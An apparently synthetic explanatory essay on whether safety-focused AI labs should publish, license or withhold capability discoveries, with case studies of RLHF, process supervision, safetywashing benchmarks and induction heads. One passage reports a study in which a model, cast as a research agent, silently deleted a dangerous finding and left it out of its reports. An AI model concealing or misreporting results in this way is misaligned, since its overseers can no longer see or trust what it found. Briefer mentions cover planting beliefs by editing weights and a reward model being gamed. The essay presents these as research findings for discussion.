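# What a safety-focused AI lab should do with capability discoveries it did not set out to make

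## The choice a safety lab faces

A safety-focused lab is an organisation whose stated main purpose is to reduce risks from artificial intelligence, whether or not it also sells AI products. Its staff study why models misbehave, test them for dangerous abilities and look for ways to fix the problems they find. Some of that work also shows how to make AI systems more capable, and the lab then has to decide with whom, if anyone, to share the result.

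Suppose a researcher at such a lab wants to know why a model flatters its users. The researcher traces the habit to a small group of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), retrains only those, and the flattery stops. The retraining also costs a tenth of the usual amount, and further tests show that the saving applies to any task. If the lab publishes, university groups with little money can check the repair and build on it, but the method also helps every company that wants a stronger model sooner. If the lab keeps quiet, nobody outside can check the repair or use it, and a competitor may discover the saving within months anyway.

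The example is invented, but similar training methods exist. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses for research into the inner workings of language models, describes several. One saves memory by updating only the components that need the largest corrections during training, since 1% of a model's components can account for 99% of the corrections' total size. Another produced significant gains while changing less than 1% of the model.

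A *capability discovery* is a method, insight or test result that shows how to make AI systems more capable or reveals a new ability in one. It is *incidental* if the lab came across it during safety work or testing without seeking it for its own sake. Many such discoveries are *dual-use*, meaning people can use them to protect or to harm. *Spillover* occurs when people outside the lab use a discovery for purposes the lab did not intend. *Follow-on work* is later research or products that build on a discovery.

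### Why safety work turns up capability discoveries

People who understand a system can improve it more easily. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a forum post of April 2023, applies this argument to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes internally. It adds that such research likely helps capability in proportion to how much it helps safety. That seems right, because a tool that could show where a model is concealing something could presumably also show where it is wasting computation.

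By 2023, interpretability had advanced capabilities much less than the theory suggested it could. According to the same post, it had contributed very little, and most advances had come from high-level insights plus trial and error. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers who gave opinions in the post, added that many techniques for making a model easier to interpret make it worse at its task. But a young field may look harmless only because it does not work very well yet. According to the post, a few publishing decisions will also account for most of the impact, so a lab that has published five minor papers without harm has learned very little about the risk of publishing a major one.

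Safety researchers also measure capability routinely, because developers are unlikely to adopt a repair that ruins the product. In August 2026, Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described an experiment in which copies of its model Claude devised repairs for unwanted behavior in other models. Anthropic excluded any method that hurt those models' general capabilities. A lab that follows this sensible rule has to test general capability after every attempted repair, and it will sometimes see the score go up.

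Testing leads to discoveries more directly. To learn whether a model can break into a computer network, testers have to give it the best chance of succeeding, with good tools and instructions. If it succeeds, they learn both that the ability exists and how to bring it out. Methods for repairing a model can also be misused. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods for rewriting particular facts inside a model's parameters. A developer can use these to remove a false or harmful belief, but an attacker can use them to plant one, and the tampering becomes harder to notice as the methods become more precise.

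An AI model can also make the discovery. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told several models that they were autonomous research agents, that they had verified a dangerous result, and that their reports often leaked to the military. One such result was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes it deleted the result and did not report it. Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models rarely deleted anything, and disclosed the deletion whenever they did. The set-up was artificial, since the models had not really discovered anything, but a lab cannot apply any policy to a discovery that its own software has deleted.

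### Ideas, artefacts and facts about the world

How a discovery spreads depends a good deal on what it consists of. An idea such as "retrain only these parameters" fits in a sentence, so employees who change jobs take it with them, and the lab can't get it back. Others can also discover it without access to the lab's work, which is called *independent rediscovery*. But people need skill and computing power to use an idea, and this slows its spread.

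An artefact is something that somebody has to copy, such as code or a model's weights (its trained parameters). A lab can guard a file far better than an idea that can be stated in a sentence, but once the file is out, the person who has it may need very little skill to use it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Barez and colleagues point out that its users can remove any filter the developer put around it. Recalling such a model is difficult, perhaps impossible.

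If a lab finds a flaw in a widely used cipher and keeps quiet, people will go on using the cipher, and the lab's silence won't protect them from the next person who finds the flaw. Someone has to tell the people who can replace the cipher. The usual compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling those who can fix a weakness first and the public later, on an agreed date. Likewise, keeping quiet about a dangerous ability found in a test doesn't stop others from finding it, because similar models built elsewhere will probably have it too.

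Many AI papers release some combination of an insight, code and model weights, and each helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider a paper that comes with code and a trained model. The insight matters most to highly capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Less capable groups get more from the code, which experts could have reconstructed from the paper. The weights help people who could not afford to train the model. If the lab in the opening example published its diagnosis of flattery but withheld the training code, it would inconvenience amateurs, but a good engineer at a rival company could work out the rest from the diagnosis.

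### Four options and the rules behind them

A lab can *publish* a discovery, making it available to anyone, or *license* it, letting others use it under a contract that sets conditions. It can also *restrict* a result or system to chosen users, or *withhold* it, keeping it inside the lab or between the lab and a government. Labs can withhold whole models as well as methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

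A lab can also treat the parts of a discovery differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that developers generally publish the high-level findings of tests for biological risk, except where a finding would confirm a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness. This exception is awkward because a developer may not know which tier a test belongs in until it has the result, and outsiders may then draw conclusions if it publishes nothing.

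A *transfer rule* is any policy, contract or law that decides who may receive a discovery and on what terms. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from filing. In return, the inventor must publicly explain how it works. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law punishes people who steal it or break a confidence, but not people who discover it independently. A contract, such as a licence or an employee's non-disclosure agreement, binds only those who sign it. Export controls require government permission to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. A government secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application and delays the patent until the order ends.

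Of these five, only the patent stops someone who independently rediscovers the result from using it in the country where the patent applies, and it requires the lab to publish how the result works. A patent is also not much help with a flaw in a cipher, since patent law generally does not cover bare mathematical facts. No single one of these rules gives a lab both secrecy and control over other people's use.

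### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but initially withheld the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw customarily warns the maker before making it public. Critics, also drawing on computer security, argued that attackers would build their own text generators regardless and that defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that the delay was achieving little.

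Shevlane and Dafoe thought that all this borrowing had gone too far. They ask a narrow question, which is whether publishing a result that people could misuse leads on balance to more misuse or to less. (Economic growth, scientific progress and the other benefits of openness go into a separate tally.)

Publishing a result gives attackers little if they would have found it themselves or heard of it from one another. It also gives them little if they cannot use it, either because they do not follow the research or because the paper leaves out too much for them to fill in. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the result but not to have found it. The zone extends to more skilled attackers when only a handful of scientists could have produced the result, and to less skilled ones when the result is a ready-made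 attack program that takes little skill to run.

The same two tests apply to defenders, who may already know about the danger or may be unable to act on the news. Defenders also need a fix to exist and to reach everyone who is exposed. This is often possible with software, because programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Software flaws are also common enough that attackers would probably have found a published one themselves. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, such as a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, has hardly any defensive use.

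Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security, because AI misuse so often exploits social habits. Criminals have already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software patch can change that habit. Software that detects fakes offers limited protection because attackers can train their systems to evade it. Running it on every call would also amount to surveillance.

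This argument is strongest for the fakes of 2019. It is weaker when a model's dangerous ability is finding flaws in software, because defenders can patch the flaws and early warning helps them a lot. The framework also fits the cheaper-training example only loosely, because that example has no attacker. The worry is that a company will build a stronger model sooner and with less care. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the structural effects of technology spreading, such as military instability, though an appendix extends their reasoning to people who use research negligently. Applied to negligent use, the framework weighs against publishing the training trick. A rival lab is well within the Goldilocks zone, with the staff and computers to use the saving immediately, and it is hard to say what a fix would be.

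Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Of these, 59% agreed that institutions should review the ethical implications of work before publishing it. But 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while 22% said the same of the trained model. Only 17% of the people approached took part, and opinions may have changed in the seven years since. If labs acted on those views, they would withhold trained models from people with little money or skill but share methods with their best-equipped competitors. As a modest corrective, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that every technical paper on alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) include a short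 assessment of whether its technique makes dangerous misuse easier.

### What a delay is worth

A crude model, for illustration only, shows how these considerations trade off. Let *T* be the *holding time*, the number of months a discovery stays out of others' hands before it leaks or someone finds it independently. Let *h* be the harm that withholding averts each month, *b* the benefit it forgoes each month, and *c* the fixed cost of secrecy, such as separate computers and vetting for staff. The units are arbitrary so long as *h*, *b* and *c* share them. Then

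value of withholding = *T*(*h* − *b*) − *c*

If *h* = 5, *b* = 3 and *c* = 6, withholding a secret that lasts two months is worth 2 × 2 − 6 = −2, and the lab would have done better to publish. If the secret lasts twelve months, withholding is worth 12 × 2 − 6 = +18. It breaks even at three months. A lab that thinks two months and twelve months equally likely should expect withholding to be worth +8 on average, but also expect to regret its decision half the time.

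The model is just as sensitive to *b*. If *b* rises from 3 to 4.5, even a twelve-month hold only breaks even, and if *b* exceeds *h*, holding the finding longer increases the loss. For safety findings, *b* may well be large. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research needs radical openness from the start, with several teams trying to replicate and break each result, because safety depends on a system's worst-case behavior, not its average behavior. A repair that one lab has tested in private might not work.

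Even so, *T* is usually the least certain term. A lab can calculate *c* from its own budget, estimate *b* by asking collaborators what they would do with the result, and get some evidence about *h* from its own tests. But *T* depends on strangers, who may be working on the same problem and have the same reasons to hide their work. The lab may not even notice when *T* has run out, because a thief or a rival may keep quiet about having the result.

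Events in 2026 suggest that *T* can be very short. Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis was a long-standing conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. A month later, the two companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, about four hours apart. 张 (2026) noted in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs shared some ideas but differed at several key steps.

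The two announcements were four hours apart, but the discoveries could have been much further apart. Either company might have had its proof for weeks and rushed it out after hearing a rumour. These were also famous problems that many people wanted to solve, whereas perhaps nobody else is looking for what a lab discovers incidentally. That would lengthen *T*. But rivals now often ask the same model, which would shorten it. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes how a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways and arrived at proofs for the same problem. If a discovery is within reach of a model that anyone can rent, the holding time may be however long it takes somebody to ask.

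Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that out of the calculation and have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In the model, *T* may be two months for every lab only because every lab expects the others to publish within two months. If all of them held back, *T* might be twelve months, and the same calculation would give +18. That is a good argument for a rule that binds every lab, but it is less help to a lab deciding alone, which would bear all the drawbacks of secrecy and still gain only two months' delay.

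### Four questions about any transfer rule

Past attempts to control a discovery, in AI or in older fields such as cryptography and genetics, can replace some of this guesswork with evidence. The first question about each attempt is how long the discovery stayed contained. The second, nearly as important, is who obtained it anyway, because a rule that keeps a result from amateurs for twenty years may keep it from a foreign intelligence service for only a few weeks, and the harm depends on which of the two was dangerous. The third is how much the rule hindered protective work by denying access to people who could have made repairs or caught errors.

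The model has no term for the last question, whether the rule changed its holder's purpose. Licences bring in money, restricted access creates favoured customers, and a secret method gives its owner a lead over competitors. Any of these can encourage *mission drift*, the gradual replacement of an organisation's stated purpose by another, often commercial, one. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that this drift is hard to see from the inside, because the future could go so many ways that a motivated person can always find one in which the convenient choice was also the safe one. Its examples include WebGPT, a system that let a language model browse the internet. The researcher's colleagues justified it as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and it became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A lab that stands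 to profit from a release will likewise find it easy to persuade itself that *T* is two months.

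## Training from human feedback: a safety method published in 2017

In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' behavior. The method, now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), came out of alignment research. Five years later it helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. Safety researchers still disagree about whether publishing it was a mistake.

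### How the method works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for each attempt at a task and adjusts its parameters to get more. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for how well an egg is scrambled. If the programmer uses a rough substitute, the program will often maximise the substitute and scramble the egg badly.

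RLHF gets the rule from people's choices. People look at two outputs and pick the better one, many times over. The developers then fit a second neural network, the *reward model*, to those choices. It gives each output a score *r*, and the scores of two outputs predict how often people will prefer one to the other:

probability that people prefer A to B = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

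If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula, which works much like the one behind chess ratings, predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developers' software adjusts the reward model to bring its predictions closer to what people chose. The developers then train the AI system by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward. The reward model can score millions of attempts that no person ever sees, so a few thousand human choices can guide a large amount of training.

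### The 2017 experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues connected the method to the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that do not match human values. They tested it on eight simulated-robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true score from the program. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and took three to five seconds to choose between them.

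With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as when they were trained on the true score. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The program never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a standard program trained on the score, because the contractors rewarded any progress toward passing another car. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage.

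In one test, the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training. The program sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. It was maximising a reward model that had captured only part of the goal.

The basic idea was already public. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same approach as papers by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, which dealt with much simpler problems. They showed that the approach worked on hard problems with little human feedback. They also wrote in their first paragraph that removing the need for a hand-written reward could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". RLHF is therefore only loosely an incidental discovery, since they expected it to make AI more useful and published it anyway.

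### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to use the method on language models immediately. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, and it finished its first language project the next year. In a follow-up paper, the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some members began adding it to one.

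*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained its language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and first trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained GPT-3 further to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

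The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

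The contractors judged whether an answer was useful, and a model can give more useful answers without knowing any more, so their ratings may overstate the gain in capability. RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though the team recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original kind of training text into the process. RLHF seems to have brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had but that ordinary users struggled to use, which is nearly as valuable to a company selling a product as new abilities would be.

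InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not others. On tasks such as summarising a given text, it made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it was also better at following bad instructions, and when the researchers told both models to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way on conversations. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Google and Microsoft were racing to respond.

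### Did RLHF speed up AI?

On 25 January 2023, Christiano defended working on RLHF. Before 2017, he wrote, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in the harder problem of what to do when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. He argued that somebody had to get the simple method working first. Several proposals for supervising stronger systems, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same components as RLHF.

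He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner. He argued that RLHF had so far mattered little to revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed RLHF once it became valuable. He also thought that holding AI back by leaving it unhelpful would backfire. People would underestimate AI for longer, then catch up abruptly with more money, leaving less time for safety research on systems close to the dangerous ones.

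One critic, replying beneath the essay, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's release. The critic saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out.

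The disagreement shrank once Christiano and the critic compared numbers. The critic was measuring the $10 billion against total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that an increase of 2–5% was plausible. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks and attributed at least half of that to RLHF, which comes to at least one or two months. These are guesses, and nobody has found a good way to check them.

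Within weeks, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for insulting and threatening its users, and outsiders suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took Sydney's behavior as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that well-made models without RLHF did not, which suggested poor training data. The episode is weak evidence for either view because nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

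The basic idea had been public since 2012 in Akrour's papers, so a competent group would probably have scaled it up within a year or two of having a language model worth the trouble. According to the critic, the only capability-focused lab besides OpenAI with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT was Anthropic. Many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI, and two of the 2017 paper's six authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had helped to found it. DeepMind also trained a chatbot with RLHF in 2022, but it had co-written the original paper and had since hired Irving. Neither lab rediscovered the method independently, but this isn't strong evidence that rediscovery would have been slow, because nobody needs to rediscover a published method.

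Much of this argument is about using RLHF, which is a separate decision from publishing it. OpenAI built ChatGPT itself, so if it had kept the 2017 paper secret, it would still have had the method and might have launched the same product with a longer lead over its rivals. Publication mattered more afterwards, when other companies wanted chatbots and could read how to train them. A transfer rule that covers only papers would not have applied to ChatGPT, the product that started the race.

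Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, objects to methods like RLHF on grounds that do not depend on how many weeks RLHF saved. He argues that these methods draw in money and talent by keeping AI acceptable to customers, governments and the press, and that militaries and criminals can then adapt the same methods to their own ends. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the destructive power that very capable AI would give to anyone who had it, and that controlling individual systems would not remove this danger. If so, much alignment work brings the danger sooner without reducing it.

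This is the strongest reply, but it is too broad to help a lab choose a transfer rule, because it counts against almost any alignment method that improves a product, published or not. Many alignment researchers also reject one of its premises, because they think a large part of the danger is AI systems escaping human control. Nielsen grants that control could help and admits to not knowing what to do instead.

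Christiano conceded in the comments that most of the follow-up safety research did not work well on models of GPT-3's size and seemed to start working only later. This may be the most damaging point about RLHF in particular. He had expected the harder methods to give interesting results on much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something else. In the previous section's model, *b*, the benefit lost for each month of secrecy, was lower than the people who published had believed.

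### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

OpenAI published another dual-use training method in May 2023. A model that solves a problem step by step can make two mistakes that cancel out and still reach the right answer. *Outcome supervision* checks only the answer, so it rewards the faulty reasoning. *Process supervision* has people judge every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argued in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that process supervision was inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. A model trained only on outcomes might learn to get good results by means nobody wanted.

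People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, marking each step as good, bad or neutral. Researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then had a version of GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each new problem and used the reward model to choose one. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplying these probabilities gave the solution's score. Ten steps at 95% give a score of about 60%, but if one drops to 10%, the score falls to about 6%, so a single bad step usually keeps a solution from being chosen.

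This system solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of hard competition questions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, accuracy was 72.9% with process supervision and 63.8% with outcome supervision. The large reward models were trained on different data, so the team also ran a fairer comparison using small models trained on identical data. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data tested. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind had found no such advantage on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attributed the different findings to their study's use of many more labels.

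Safety methods often reduce performance, an effect researchers call an *alignment tax*. Lightman and colleagues reported a negative tax for process supervision, meaning that it improved performance, and welcomed the result because developers would then want to adopt the safer method. But that improvement is also a capability discovery. Seven months later, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) included process supervision in its survey of such improvements, and put the advantage of process supervision over outcome supervision at about 8%.

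OpenAI released all 800,000 labels, and other groups soon found ways to replace human labelers. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects that produced step labels automatically. In the usual approach, a model completes a partial solution many times, and the latest step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) applied this to mathematics and programming with Google's PaLM 2 models. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but no person has endorsed the reasoning. A step scores well if it tends to lead to the right answer. That is close to the outcome-based reward that Lightman and colleagues had warned about, so the follow-on work lost much of the safety rationale even though it kept the performance gain.

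Process supervision contributed less than one might expect to later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried reward models that score each step while developing its R1 model, but found them not worth the effort. It mainly rewarded correct final answers instead. OpenAI has not published full details of how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, but Lightman and several co-authors worked on it. What they had learned about training models on mathematics probably helped, whether or not o1 used step labels.

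There is clearer evidence that step-by-step checking is still used to test finished work. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) uses language models to check whether each step of a solution follows from the earlier ones. In August 2026, *Thinking Costs Tokens* cited Lightman and colleagues' result in support of a program that checks the arithmetic and sources behind answers to financial questions. Both uses are close to the original aim of catching bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer.

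### Measuring the overlap between safety and capability

Arguments about whether a piece of work counts as safety or capability often go unresolved. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace some of them with measurement. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's scores into a single capabilities score, weighting the tests to make the models differ as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.

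Next they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model is always safer by that benchmark, and −100% means it is always less safe. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The team treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
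|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
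| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. A company could raise those scores by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. They particularly criticized *scalable oversight*, research into supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, which commonly uses QuALITY as a test set. They objected that people increasingly used "scalable oversight" to mean process-based feedback and better mathematics scores.

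Two standard measures of calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, led to opposite conclusions about whether calibration tracks accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, because its formula also rewards being right. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

These correlations describe benchmarks across many models, but a lab with a new method needs to know what the method does to one model. The Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model, even though it misleads across models. Similarly, human preference correlates strongly with capability across models, yet people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a model more than a hundred times its size, which presumably knew far more. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since random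 numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Correlation also cannot identify a cause. More capable models may be more sycophantic because of their ability, or because their developers did something else differently.

A lab that routinely tests a model's general capability after each attempted repair would have noticed process supervision immediately, because it raised mathematics scores. The lab might have missed RLHF, which lowered several ability scores but changed the industry far more. Because gains in measured ability don't reliably predict commercial effect, a lab should also ask whether its method would make people want to use the model.

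### How open publication turned out

OpenAI and DeepMind published RLHF without trying to hold it back. More than five years still passed between the paper and ChatGPT, because language models first had to become good enough for ordinary people to want to talk to them. Labs have since become more cautious. According to press reports in April 2025, Google DeepMind now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Under that rule, the 2017 paper would have appeared in December instead of June, with no visible effect on the launch of ChatGPT.

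Publication made the method available to everyone, including companies with little interest in its original purpose. Nielsen points to DeepSeek, whose models appeared to have few or no safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Publication also let outside researchers study how RLHF fails and propose repairs without asking OpenAI's permission. If the method had stayed secret, only the few people with the strongest commercial reasons to think it worked could have done this research.

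It is harder to say whether RLHF changed OpenAI's purpose, because the company's change of structure had separate causes. But RLHF did give the safety and product teams the same task, making the model do what users asked, and some of the safety team moved over to product work. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that improving the alignment of existing models was a more cost-effective investment than training larger ones, at least for the things OpenAI's customers wanted. This was a strong argument for funding the safety team, but it depended on customer demand.

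## Induction heads: an interpretability finding used to design new models

Induction heads are a clearer case of an incidental discovery than RLHF, whose developers expected it to make AI more useful. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a mechanistic interpretability study of how language models pick up patterns from their input text. Nine months later, a group based mainly at Stanford used the findings to help design a new kind of language model.

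### How an induction head works

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most large models are *Transformers*, which are stacks of layers containing *attention heads*. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues patterns. If the text contains "A B" and "A" appears again, the induction head raises the probability of "B".

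Suppose a story has mentioned Mrs Dursley and the latest token is "Mrs". When the model first processed "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer attached a label to it, meaning roughly "the token before this one was Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, finds the token with that label and predicts that it will come next. This process doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so the same pair of heads will also continue a repeated string of random tokens. Researchers identify induction heads by testing for this.

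*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after its induction heads formed. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how much induction heads contribute to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. This ability lets people teach a model a task by putting a few examples in the request. In standard Transformers with more than one layer, the ability appeared abruptly, early in training, just as the induction heads formed. Before the change, a typical model gave the correct token less than 1.2 times as much probability at the 500th position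 in a text as at the 50th. Afterwards, the ratio was about 1.5. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, hardly improved.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the researchers also removed heads from small models and measured the effect. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they called the evidence for those models correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the test to models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using artificial sequences. Without induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

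Anthropic's researchers had safety reasons for the work. In-context learning can change a model's behavior after training, which makes that behavior harder to predict. Some safety researchers had also speculated that in-context learning might hide an optimization process with its own aims, though Olsson and colleagues saw no sign of one.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also described a small improvement to the Transformer. An attention head finds earlier tokens by matching against a label called a *key*. The researchers let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, a step that normally requires the first of the two heads in an induction circuit. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. The researchers made the change to test their theory, but it could also give ideas to anyone designing a new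 model.

### Turning the finding into a test

Attention is expensive for long texts. It compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A *state-space model* avoids this by keeping a running summary, or state, of fixed size:

new state = *A* × old state + *B* × new token

output = *C* × new state

Training determines the values of *A*, *B* and *C*. The computation per token stays the same regardless of text length, but the state has to hold everything the model will need later. By 2022 such models did well on audio and poorly on language.

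In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) set out to learn why. They created a test based on the induction head, in which a special marker appears in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. A related test, *associative recall*, uses several pairs. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2.

Two existing state-space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, failed the induction test badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens from different places. They built a layer called H3 to supply both. It computes three signals from each token, *Q*, *K* and *V*, and combines them with two state-space models:

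output = *Q* × long memory(one-step memory(*K*) × *V*)

In the example, when the model reads "2", the one-step memory still holds "a". Multiplying the two signals stores "2" in the part of the long memory reserved for "a". When "a" appears again, *Q* selects that part and the layer outputs "2". The one-step memory does nearly the same job as Anthropic's blended keys.

The team then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their *perplexity*. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The team also trained hybrids that kept two attention layers out of twelve.

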